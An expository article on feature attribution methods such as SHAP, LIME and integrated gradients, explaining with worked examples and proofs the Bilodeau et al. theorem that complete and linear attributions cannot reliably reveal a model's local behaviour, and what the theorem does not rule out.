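# Impossibility theorems for feature attribution methods

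## What do feature attribution methods compute?

A feature attribution method takes one prediction of a machine-learning model and gives each input feature a score for its part in that prediction. The features can be the entries on a loan form, the words of an e-mail or the pixels of a photograph. A heat map of the pixel scores for a photograph is called a saliency map. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists clinical trials, intensive-care alarms and cancer diagnosis among the uses of the two best-known methods, SHAP and integrated gradients. It also contains the most prominent of several theorems, all published since 2019, about what people cannot learn from these scores.

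### One borrower, one output

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) gives a real example in which a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicted whether borrowers would default. For one borrower, the model's output was 1.00, compared with an average of 0.53 over the whole data set. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divided the 0.47 difference among the borrower's features and assigned 0.36 of it to the unpaid loan balance.

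A borrower who sees the 0.36 probably hopes to learn what to change, reasoning that if the balance counts so heavily, paying some of it off should lower the predicted risk. Finding which change to an input would improve the model's decision is called recourse. Lenders also have a legal reason to care, because US credit law requires notices after a refusal. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) lists these notices among the pressures behind the demand for explanations.

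An auditor wants to know whether a model uses spurious features, which it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome, so a model could do well in testing by using the number. The auditor hopes that a spurious feature will get a large score if the model uses it, and that a score of zero means the model does not.

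Both hopes concern what Bilodeau and colleagues call counterfactual behaviour, which is how the model's output changes when one feature moves within a distance δ of its present value and the others stay fixed. In their version of recourse, the user wants to know whether the average output over values from xⱼ to xⱼ + δ exceeds the average over values from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ. In their version of the spurious-feature task, the user must distinguish a model whose output stays constant as xⱼ rises by up to δ from one whose output shifts by at least ε. These questions are deliberately easy. Real recourse also involves costs and several features at once, but good advice about income still requires knowing whether more of it helps.

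### Methods that stay near the input

The oldest approach uses the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with linear models, where the size of a pixel's weight measures how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear. Close to any one image, though, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the output:

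Gradientⱼ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ

The score is the rate at which the output changes when feature j changes very slightly and the other features stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues used the absolute value of this rate in their saliency maps.

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate over distances too small to matter, and they plotted the derivatives for one pixel swinging widely between two images that look the same to a human. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient, repeat this n times and take the average:

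SmoothGradⱼ(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f(x + noiseₖ)/∂xⱼ

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports little change in the maps from averaging over more than about 50 noisy copies of an image. The maps were judged by eye because there was no known right answer to compare them with.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a linear function where the gradient method differentiates. It draws samples z around the input, records the model's output for each, and finds the linear model that best reproduces those outputs, with nearby samples counting for more:

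LIME(x) = the weights w that minimise Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)² + penalty(w), summed over the samples z

Here π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between sample and input grows, and the penalty keeps the number of non-zero weights small. z′ is a human-readable form of the sample. For a text, it is a row of ones and zeros marking which words remain. For an image, it marks which patches remain and which are greyed out. A text missing half its words is not very close to the original, so for text and images LIME is local only in that it gives such samples less weight.

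LIME became known for revealing when classifiers rely on spurious features. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

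### Methods that compare the input with a baseline

A purely local score can be zero for a feature that the output depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x is the only input. Similarly, if a model stops rewarding income above a certain level, income gets a score of zero for any applicant who earns more than that.

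Their answer was to choose a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as an all-black image. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the flat function with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line between them and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, ½, by the difference between input and baseline, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

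Because of the factor (xⱼ − x′ⱼ), a feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero. With a black baseline, the factor is just the pixel value, and Smilkov and colleagues point out that a map multiplied by the pixel value can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however well the classifier recognises it. This effect can also be useful. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests explaining a refused loan with a baseline that has the applicant's own age, so that age scores zero and all the credit goes to things the applicant can change.

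### From a cooperative game to SHAP

SHAP also uses a baseline, but its formula comes from a problem about sharing money. Suppose that a company's profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who come to work on a given day. What is employee j worth? The profit that j adds, v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S), depends on who is there already. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a weighted average of this added profit over every group S that leaves j out:

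φⱼ = Σ (|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!) · (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)), summed over all S without j

where p is the number of employees and |S| the size of the group. The factorials look forbidding but have a simple meaning. If the employees arrive one at a time in random order, the weight of S is the chance that exactly the members of S have arrived before j. With three employees, the empty group has weight 1/3, each single colleague 1/6, and the pair of colleagues 1/3.

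*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as players in a cooperative game and the model's output as the profit. Unlike a company, which can open with some of its staff missing, most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so someone has to decide what a feature's absence means.

The simplest choice is to replace an absent feature by its value in a single baseline input, but the scores can then depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. Chen and colleagues describe two equivalent linear models that use gender as a feature, with a baseline of all zeros. For the same man, the score of gender is 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1. Most users therefore average over many baseline inputs, usually the training data, in one of two ways.

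Marginal SHAP draws the absent features from the baseline distribution without regard to the features that are present:

v(S) = E[f(x on S, X elsewhere)]

Conditional SHAP draws them only from cases that agree with the input on S, so that someone with a high income gets the typical savings of people with high incomes:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X = x on S]

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional form but approximated it with the marginal form, because conditional averages are hard to compute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the two forms agree only when the features are independent.

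Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a simple example of the difference between marginal and conditional SHAP. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and x₂ is always equal to x₁. The model does not use x₂. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output exceeds its average by ½. Marginal SHAP assigns ½ to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Conditional SHAP assigns ¼ to each feature, because knowing either one determines the output.

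Janzing and colleagues concluded that the marginal form is correct in principle, not just an approximation. They argued that a program's inputs cause its output, and that setting one input by hand leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, which is what the marginal average describes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports the opposing argument that marginal scores may give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated, and adds that in the real world changing one feature may change another. The marginal form also evaluates the model on mixtures of the input and other people's data, some of which would match no real person. For recourse and spurious features as defined above, however, the question is how the model responds when one input changes alone, so the copy's score of zero is the useful one. The most common software also computes the marginal form, and "SHAP" without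 a qualifier refers to it.

### Completeness and linearity

Integrated gradients and SHAP share two properties, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to every method that has both.

Completeness means that the scores sum to the model's output at the input minus its average output on the baseline:

φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E f(X)

The 0.47 in the mortgage example is such a sum. Lundberg and Lee call a version of this property local accuracy, and game theorists call it efficiency. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted it as a check that the attributions leave nothing out. They thought it especially desirable when the output's numeric value matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data.

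For SHAP, completeness holds because, in any one order, the features switch one by one from their baseline values to their actual values, and the resulting changes in output add up to the full change from f(X) to f(x). Averaging over orders and baselines preserves the sum. For IG, as a point moves along the line from x′ to x, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over the features, of ∂f/∂xⱼ times (xⱼ − x′ⱼ). Integrating the rate along the line gives f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the sum gives the total of the IG scores, so the two are equal. This requires f to be smooth enough along the line. The original IG paper required only differentiability almost everywhere, which Bilodeau and colleagues note is too weak, as Lerma and Lucas had shown. The line may run along a crease where f is not differentiable, as happens when f is the larger of two inputs and the inputs are equal all along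 the line.

Linearity requires that in an additive model, which is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The literature usually states a broader requirement, that the scores for a weighted sum of two models must be the same weighted sum of their scores. Together with a score of zero for unused features, this implies the additive version. One motive is that a random forest averages its trees, so one would expect the forest's scores to be the average of the trees' scores. More generally, Sundararajan and Najmi describe an attribution as a kind of forced linearisation of the model, which ought to preserve any linear structure the model already has.

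### A worked example

Suppose a credit model computes f = x₁ + x₁·x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is deposit, so the effect of a deposit on the output is proportional to income. The features are scaled so that the baseline is (0, 0) and the applicant is (1, 1), which give outputs of 0 and 2 respectively.

The partial derivatives are 1 + x₂ for income and x₁ for the deposit, so at the applicant's position they equal 2 and 1. IG averages each derivative along the line from the baseline, which consists of the points (α, α) for α from 0 to 1. The income derivative there is 1 + α, which averages 1.5, and the deposit derivative is α, which averages 0.5. Both features differ from the baseline by 1, so these averages are the scores. SHAP averages what each feature adds over the two possible orders. If income comes first, it adds f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 1, and the deposit then adds 1. If the deposit comes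 first, it adds nothing, because f(0, 1) = 0, and income then adds 2. The averages are 1.5 for income and 0.5 for the deposit.

| Method | Income (x₁) | Deposit (x₂) | Sum | f(x) − f(baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

SmoothGrad, averaged over enough noise samples, also gives 2 and 1, as does LIME with Gaussian samples, an intercept and no penalty. All three methods measure slopes, which need not sum to 2.

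IG and SHAP agree in this example, but they can differ for other functions. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and Najmi obtain attributions of 180 and 36 from IG but 170 and 46 from the Shapley value. Both pairs sum to 216. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), IG attributes the entire output of 1 to the first input, while the Shapley value attributes ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these two answers "somewhat subjective".

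### The additive case

In additive models the disagreement disappears. Let f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₚ(xₚ). Then SHAP and IG both give

φⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ) − E gⱼ(Xⱼ)

that is, the feature's own function at its present value, minus the average of that function over the baseline. For SHAP the reason is that switching feature j changes only the term gⱼ, whichever features have switched before it, so every difference in the weighted average is the same. For IG, the derivative with respect to xⱼ involves only gⱼ, and integrating a slope from x′ⱼ to xⱼ returns the difference between the two heights.

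Any complete and linear method must give this score. Linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature model gⱼ, which has only one score, and completeness fixes its value. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) use completeness and the rule that unused features score zero to derive the same formula for a one-feature model and a single baseline input. They take this as a sign that the usual axioms are too restrictive.

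Conditional SHAP does not follow the formula. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model x + y² on data where x is 1 and y is equally often 1 or 2, except for a rare point at x = y = 5. At that point, the formula attributes 4 to x and 22.5 to y. Conditional SHAP splits the total of 26.5 into 13.25 each, because the value of either feature there determines the other's.

For a linear model with weights wⱼ, the formula becomes wⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), as Lundberg and Lee note. Suppose a model adds 0.002 to the chance of approval for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns $40,000 when the average is $50,000. The score of income is 0.002 × (40 − 50) = −0.02. It is negative because the applicant earns less than average, even though a higher income would help. In a linear model, the user can recover the weight by dividing the score by the gap of −10. When gⱼ is a curve, this division generally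 doesn't give the slope at the applicant's income, which determines whether a little more income would help. The formula uses only the value of gⱼ at that income and its baseline average.

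## What does the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues prove?

Bilodeau and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem about complete and linear feature attribution methods in a paper posted in December 2022 and published in PNAS in 2024. Someone who sees only the scores from such a method has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing at how the model responds to a small change in one feature. This holds for every complete and linear method and every way of reading the scores, provided that the model could be any member of a moderately flexible class. The proof relies on the fact that all complete and linear methods must give a feature the same score in an additive model.

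### Reading a score as a hypothesis test

Suppose a loan applicant learns that income has a score of −0.02 and wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help. The applicant does not know the model, and many models could have produced this score. Near the applicant's current income, the output rises with income in some of these models and falls in others. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's problem as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding between two claims on limited evidence.

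Each claim corresponds to a set of models. For recourse, the null hypothesis H₀ could contain all models whose output does not rise in feature j near the input x, and the alternative H₁ all models whose output does. For a spurious feature, H₀ contains the models that are constant in feature j near x, and H₁ the models whose output shifts by at least ε. "Near x" means within δ of xⱼ. This interval is called the neighbourhood, and its radius δ depends on the user's purpose. For example, if an applicant could earn $5,000 more, a δ of $1 is too small to be useful.

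A test h maps the attribution Φ(f) to a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the user rejects H₀. For example, the rule "a positive score means that the output rises" is a test that returns 1 for positive scores and 0 for all others. More elaborate tests can combine the scores of all the features and take account of the input, the baseline and the attribution method, but the user has no information about the model beyond the attribution.

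Two numbers describe how good a test is:

Specificity = inf (1 − h(Φ(f))), over all models f in H₀

Sensitivity = inf h(Φ(f)), over all models f in H₁

Here inf means the infimum, or greatest lower bound. Specificity is therefore the probability of correctly keeping H₀ for the model in H₀ on which the test does worst, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting H₀ for the model in H₁ on which it does worst. A perfect test has a specificity and sensitivity of 1.

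In medicine, the sensitivity of a blood test is an average over patients. Here, sensitivity is the worst case over models, so a test that recognises 99 rising models out of 100 and always misses the last one has a sensitivity of 0. This definition suits a user who has no idea which model in the class produced the score, because only the worst case then gives a guarantee. A user who knows which kinds of models usually result from training may do better than these worst-case numbers.

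A user who guesses at random ignores the scores and answers "rising" with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.7, the user is right with probability 0.7 about any rising model (the sensitivity) and 0.3 about any other model (the specificity). The two sum to 1 for any fixed probability, so a test is better than random guessing only if its sensitivity and specificity sum to more than 1.

### Opposite slopes with the same score

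A model with a single feature t is enough to show how the scores fail. In the three models below, the input is t = 0, the neighbourhood has radius 1, the baseline is t = 3, and the attribution method is integrated gradients.

| Model | Formula | Behaviour on [−1, 1] | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | IG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | t − 2.5·max(0, t − 1) | rises | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| B | −t + 0.5·max(0, t − 1) | falls | 0 | −2 | +2 |
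| C | t + max(0, t − 1) | rises | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Model A equals t on the neighbourhood and then falls in a straight line from (1, 1) to (3, −2). IG multiplies the input minus the baseline, 0 − 3 = −3, by the average slope between them. The slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and −1.5 from 1 to 3, so the average is (1 × 1 + 2 × (−1.5))/3 = −2/3 and the score is −3 × (−2/3) = +2.

Model B equals −t on the neighbourhood and then follows a line from (1, −1) to (3, −2). Its slopes, −1 and −0.5, also average −2/3, so it has the same score as model A, +2, even though model A's output rises at the input and model B's falls. Model C equals model A on the neighbourhood but then climbs to (3, 5), and its score is −5.

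SHAP gives the same three scores. With one feature, there is only one order in which to switch features, so the score is f(0) − f(3).

Suppose that a user sees the score +2 and answers "rising" with probability q. The answer is right with probability q if the model is A and with probability 1 − q if it is B. However the user arrived at q, the sensitivity of the test is therefore at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q, so they sum to at most 1.

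These models are also very small. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common building block of neural networks, outputs the larger of its input and zero. Since t = max(0, t) − max(0, −t), a network with three ReLUs can compute any of the three models, using two for the slope at the input and one for the bend at t = 1. Preferring simple models would therefore not help the user choose between A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues make the general point that for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple one it gets wrong.

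### The theorem and its two assumptions

Theorem 3.3 of the paper extends the argument to any complete and linear attribution method, any two hypotheses about the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood, and any test h:

Specificity ≤ 1 − Sensitivity

The theorem makes one assumption about the baseline and another about the models. The baseline distribution must put some mass outside the neighbourhood of feature j. In the example, the baseline of 3 lies outside the interval from −1 to 1. Most applications of SHAP satisfy this easily because their baseline is the training data. In a data set of borrowers, for instance, only a few people earn within $5,000 of a particular applicant.

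The assumption matters because a baseline inside the neighbourhood can make the score informative. With the baseline at t = −1, the score in the example would be f(0) − f(−1), the change in output over the left half of the neighbourhood. Models A and B would then score +1 and −1, so the user could tell them apart.

The class of possible models must also contain the piecewise linear functions that the proof needs, which behave as the hypotheses require on the neighbourhood and continue outside it in straight pieces. Bilodeau and colleagues note that networks with ReLU units satisfy this assumption, because such networks are themselves piecewise linear. The class of linear models fails it, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere and so cannot bend outside the neighbourhood.

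### The proof

Theorem 3.3 follows from a stronger result, Theorem 3.4, which states that a model's behaviour near the input does not restrict the score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any function on the neighbourhood of x and any number s, some model in the class behaves like that function near x and has the score s for feature j. They construct this model by keeping the function unchanged in the neighbourhood and changing it outside.

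Let g be the desired behaviour on the neighbourhood, whose right-hand end is R = xⱼ + δ. Extend g beyond both ends by keeping it constant at its end values, and call the extended function ĝ. Then add a ramp that starts at R:

fⱼ(t) = ĝ(t) + c · max(0, t − R)

On the neighbourhood the ramp is zero, so fⱼ equals g there for every choice of c. By the formula for additive models, the score of feature j is

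φⱼ = g(xⱼ) − E ĝ(Xⱼ) − c · E max(0, Xⱼ − R)

If some of the baseline's mass lies to the right of R, the last average is positive. Call it B. The score then changes by −B whenever c grows by 1, and it passes through every real number as c varies. To obtain the score s, set

c = (g(xⱼ) − E ĝ(Xⱼ) − s) / B

If all the outside mass lies to the left of the neighbourhood, a ramp on that side does the same job.

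This construction produces all three models in the table. For model A, g(t) = t, so g(0) = 0. The extended function equals 1 at the baseline, and B = 3 − 1 = 2. A score of +2 requires c = (0 − 1 − 2)/2 = −1.5, which is the slope of model A beyond t = 1. For a target score of −5, the same formula gives c = 2, the slope of model C.

The ramp makes the function continuous if g is. In the paper's appendix, the corresponding function is continuous at the edges of the neighbourhood but jumps to zero further out. No ReLU network can reproduce this jump exactly, but the proof does not need it.

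To prove Theorem 3.3, let g₀ be a function that fits H₀ on the neighbourhood and g₁ one that fits H₁. Both can be extended to models that are constant in every feature except j, with the same score s for feature j and zero for the others. The two attributions are then identical, so the test rejects H₀ with the same probability q for both models. This is correct for the second model but wrong for the first, so the test is correct with probability 1 − q for the first and q for the second. Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases, so they are at most 1 − q and q, and their sum is at most 1.

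Also telling the user the model's output at x would not help in the recourse problem. Adding a constant to a model changes neither its scores nor whether it rises, so the two models can be shifted to have equal outputs at x. By completeness, their average outputs on the baseline are then equal too. Models A and B already meet both conditions, since each equals 0 at x and −2 at the baseline.

Theorem 3.4 implies something harsher about tests that do use the scores. In the one-feature case, every score s belongs to some model in H₀ and to some model in H₁. The sensitivity of a test is therefore the lowest value that h takes for any score, and its specificity is 1 minus the highest value. Their sum is

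Specificity + Sensitivity = 1 − (sup h − inf h)

where sup stands for the supremum, or least upper bound. The sum reaches 1 only if h is constant, which means that the user ignores the score. The natural rule that a positive score means a rising output has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 0, because model B refutes it in one direction and model C in the other. Judged by the worst case, paying attention to the score is worse than tossing a coin.

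The theorem concerns people who see only the attribution. A user who can run the model can easily avoid this limitation by querying the model directly at several values of the feature, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

### Level and slope

All the models in the proof are additive. This is surprising, because the usual explanation for the weaknesses of attribution methods is that features interact in ways that a single number per feature cannot represent. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give a result of this kind in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They consider whether the scores of any n features sum to the change in output when those features are removed. IG and the four other methods they compare achieve this for all n only if the model behaves linearly, because, they argue, one number per feature leaves too few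 degrees of freedom to capture non-linear interactions.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues holds because the score measures the height of the curve gⱼ relative to its baseline average, while the user wants to know its slope. Questions about recourse and spurious features both depend on how the curve behaves near the present value. Similarly, knowing that a village lies 200 metres above the average height of the country doesn't tell a hiker whether the path out leads up or down. The theorem does not depend on interactions between features.

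A lender therefore does not solve the problem by replacing a neural network with an additive model if applicants still receive only the scores. With an additive model, the lender could solve it by publishing the curve gⱼ, from which an applicant can read both the level and the slope.

The distinction between level and slope is older than the theorem. Ancona and colleagues distinguish local attributions, which describe the response to infinitesimally small changes, from global attributions, which describe a feature's effect compared with a baseline. They use the example of an investor whose capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The local attributions are the slopes, 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns far more in the second investment. If the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the global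 attributions with a baseline of zero are $105,000 and $10,000. This reverses the ranking, but both rankings are correct because local and global attributions measure different things.

Ancona and colleagues concluded that global and local attribution do different tasks, which coincide only when the model is linear. For a nonlinear model, dividing the global score by the input's distance from the baseline gives only the average slope between them. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no other way of processing the global score recovers the local answer either.

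*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) traces the difference to the reference population, the set of cases over which a method averages. Both marginal and conditional Shapley values draw on the whole population, even though the explanation concerns one person. A tangent line at x, by contrast, predicts the model's output only near x. The proof of Theorem 3.4 uses the fact that the model's behaviour for people unlike the applicant affects the applicant's score.

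### Recourse

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the general theorem to the two practical tasks. In recourse, the user compares the model's average outputs just above and just below xⱼ. Both averages depend only on the neighbourhood, so by the theorem, specificity and sensitivity sum to at most 1.

The applicant in the earlier example earns $40,000, against a baseline of $50,000, and has a score of −0.02 for income. Suppose δ is $5,000. One model that could give this score is linear, with each extra $1,000 of income adding 0.002 to the chance of approval.

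In another possible model, the chance of approval falls by 0.002 per thousand dollars of income between $35,000 and $45,000, perhaps because people lose a public subsidy that helps them to repay. It then rises by 0.006 per thousand between $45,000 and $50,000. From $40,000 to the baseline, the chance falls by 0.01 and then rises by 0.03, so the applicant's chance is again 0.02 below the baseline's and income has the same score of −0.02.

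If an applicant takes the negative score to mean "my income is too low" and earns $5,000 more, the chance of approval rises by 0.01 under the first model and falls by 0.01 under the second. The opposite reading, that more income would hurt the applicant, is wrong under the first model. Neither model is absurd, and the outputs of both can easily stay between 0 and 1. A model that outputs probabilities cannot produce arbitrarily large scores, so Theorem 3.4 does not fully apply to it, but Theorem 3.3 requires only one score that two opposite models share.

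### Spurious features

The theorem also applies to an auditor's search for spurious features, and the auditor can go wrong in both directions.

A feature can score zero even though the model responds to it. With the input, neighbourhood and baseline from the table, the function t − 1.5·max(0, t − 1) rises with slope 1 around the input and then returns to 0 at t = 3. Its outputs at the input and the baseline are equal, so its score is 0. If t were the brightness of a watermark on an X-ray, an auditor who trusted this score would clear a model whose output changes when the watermark becomes slightly brighter or darker.

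A feature can also have a large score even when the model is constant around the input. The function −max(0, t − 1) equals 0 on the whole neighbourhood and −2 at the baseline, so the feature's score is +2, as it is for models A and B. An auditor who sees +2 therefore cannot tell whether the output rises, falls or stays the same near the input.

Errors of this second kind follow from a deliberate choice in the design of IG. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan wanted a feature to get credit even where the output has stopped responding to it. Their example is a function that is flat at x = 2, where IG gives x a score of 1 and the gradient gives 0. The score of 1 is the better account of what produced the output, but the gradient correctly indicates that moving x by up to half a unit would not change it.

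Part of the auditor's reasoning holds for SHAP and IG. These methods give a score of zero to any feature the model never uses, so a non-zero score proves that the feature affects the output somewhere between the baseline and the input. But to clear a model, an auditor must infer from a score near zero that the model does not use the feature near x, and Bilodeau and colleagues reject that inference.

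### The gradient and very small changes

The gradient is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, and it measures a slope directly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it answers the recourse question perfectly when the neighbourhood is small enough. This follows from the definition of a derivative. If the output of a smooth model has a slope of 2 at xⱼ, then sufficiently close to xⱼ the output is higher than its present value on the right and lower on the left. The average output is therefore higher on the right than on the left, so the sign of the gradient gives the correct answer.

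A smaller neighbourhood does not help complete and linear methods. For a radius of 0.001, model A can equal t up to t = 0.001 and then follow a straight line to (3, −2). Model B can be adapted in the same way, with −t in place of t. Both scores are still +2, because the outputs at 0 and 3 have not changed. The same holds for every radius greater than zero.

However, the gradient's advantage is smaller than this contrast suggests, because the size of a "small enough" neighbourhood depends on the model. For example, the graph of f(t) = t − 0.02·sin(100t) is the line f = t with ripples no higher than 0.02. At t = 0 its slope is 1 − 2 = −1, so the gradient indicates a falling output. This is right for a radius of 0.01 but wrong for a radius of 1, over which the output rises from about −1 to about 1. A user who sees only the gradient does not know which of these radii it is valid for.

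If the user must fix δ before knowing the model, and the model can be any smooth function, the gradient has the same worst case as SHAP and IG, because adding a ripple can give the function any slope at x while hardly changing its averages over the neighbourhood. A bound on the curvature prevents this. If the second derivative never exceeds K in size and the slope at xⱼ is m, the output must keep rising or falling in the same direction up to a distance of |m|/K.

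Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a related result about the gradient. They show that if a model can be any differentiable function with values between −1 and 1, learning its gradient at one point does not reduce the ability of the remaining possible models to fit random labels. They prove this by taking the function that best fits a given set of labels and altering it only in a tiny region around the point, which gives the gradient the required value without changing the fit. So the perfect answer that Bilodeau and colleagues obtain from the gradient may apply only to changes too small to matter to a borrower.

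### How often the sign is wrong

A worst case can be very rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues add a result about frequency. In Proposition 3.10, they use the simple polynomials f(x) = a·xⁿ − x and find that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction in which the output moves at least a quarter of the time. The quarter is rounded down from 0.2858, the probability that a standard normal variable lies between ½ and 2.

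The case n = 4 shows how this interval can arise. Let the baseline be 0 and the input x ≈ 0.794, so that x³ = ½. The score is f(x) − f(0) = x·(a/2 − 1), which is negative when a is less than 2. The slope is 4a·x³ − 1 = 2a − 1, which is positive when a is greater than ½. The score and slope have opposite signs only when a is strictly between ½ and 2, where the output rises at x but the score is negative. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, the score has the wrong sign with probability 0.2858.

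The bound of a quarter needs a baseline on which the average output is zero. Completeness makes the score equal to f(x) minus the average output on the baseline, but the published proof leaves this average out. The omission does not matter when the baseline is 0, because f(0) = 0 for every a. If the baseline moves to 0.7 and everything else stays the same, the score is negative only when a is less than about 0.60. The sign is then wrong only when a is between 0.50 and 0.60, which has a probability of about 3 per cent.

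When n is odd, any baseline distribution that is symmetric around zero meets this condition, because the outputs at x and −x cancel. Errors can then be even more frequent. Take f(x) = x³ − x. At x = 2 the score is 6 and the slope is 11, so the sign is right. At x = −2 the slope is still 11 but the score is −6, so the sign is wrong. For almost every pair x and −x, the scores are opposite and the slopes are equal, so exactly one of the two scores has the wrong sign. For inputs from a symmetric distribution, the sign of the score is therefore wrong half the time.

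Users can avoid some of these errors by dividing the score by the signed difference between the input and the baseline's mean. In the linear model f(x) = x, where the sign is also wrong for every negative input, this division corrects all the wrong signs. For x³ − x, it gives x² − 1, which is positive when |x| exceeds 1, but the slope 3x² − 1 is positive when |x| exceeds 0.577. The corrected sign is therefore wrong when |x| is between 0.577 and 1, which is the case for about 25 per cent of inputs from a standard normal distribution.

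## What does the theorem not rule out?

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues rules out a guarantee, but it does not show how often attribution scores mislead people in practice. It applies only to someone who has one attribution for one input. Several papers that cite the theorem misstate it.

### Worst cases and trained models

Bilodeau and colleagues write on a poster about their work that SHAP and IG "may be no better than random guessing". The word "may" matters because the theorem requires only one pair of models with equal scores and opposite behaviour, however rare such pairs are. Suppose a thousand credit models all give an applicant's income the score −0.02, and the output rises with income in 950 of them. An applicant who guesses that the output rises with income is right for 95 per cent of the models. The theorem is consistent with that success rate, and also with one of 5 per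 cent.

Any statement about frequency needs a probability distribution over models, like the one in Proposition 3.10 for simple polynomials. For real applications, the relevant distribution is over the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that these models could avoid the constructed cases without contradicting their theorem.

Training could help by favouring simple shapes. Suppose training produces only additive models that either rise everywhere or fall everywhere in each feature. This excludes model A from the earlier table, which rises and then falls. If the whole baseline lies above the input, a positive score then means that the output falls as the feature increases, and a negative score means that it rises. Model B falls everywhere and scores +2, while model C rises everywhere and scores −5, so the sign correctly shows the direction for both.

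Someone who knew the training data might also be able to guess the direction without any score. Models A and B have the same outputs at t = 0 and t = 3, but at t = 1 model A outputs 1 and model B outputs −1, so training cases near t = 1 would fit one model better than the other. Both examples rely on knowledge that the user in the theorem does not have. Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on trained networks to investigate whether real networks are regular enough for such knowledge to be useful.

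### What a second attribution adds

All the models in the proof are additive, and for additive models a second attribution makes a large difference. SHAP and IG give feature j the score gⱼ(xⱼ) − E gⱼ(Xⱼ), and the second term is the same for every input. If the user also has the attribution of another input z, from the same model and with the same baseline, subtraction removes that term:

φⱼ(z) − φⱼ(x) = gⱼ(zⱼ) − gⱼ(xⱼ)

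The right-hand side is the change in output when feature j moves from xⱼ to zⱼ and the other features stay fixed. Models A and B both score +2 at t = 0, but at t = 1 model A scores 1 − (−2) = 3 and model B scores −1 − (−2) = 1. The differences, +1 and −1, show that A rises and B falls.

The loan applicant who earns $40,000 could likewise compare income scores with a colleague who earns $45,000. The colleague's score is −0.01 if the model is linear and −0.03 if it has the dip. The applicant's score is −0.02 in both cases, so earning $5,000 more would raise the chance of approval by 0.01 under the linear model and lower it by 0.01 under the model with the dip. The colleague can differ from the applicant in every other respect, because income's score in an additive model depends only on income.

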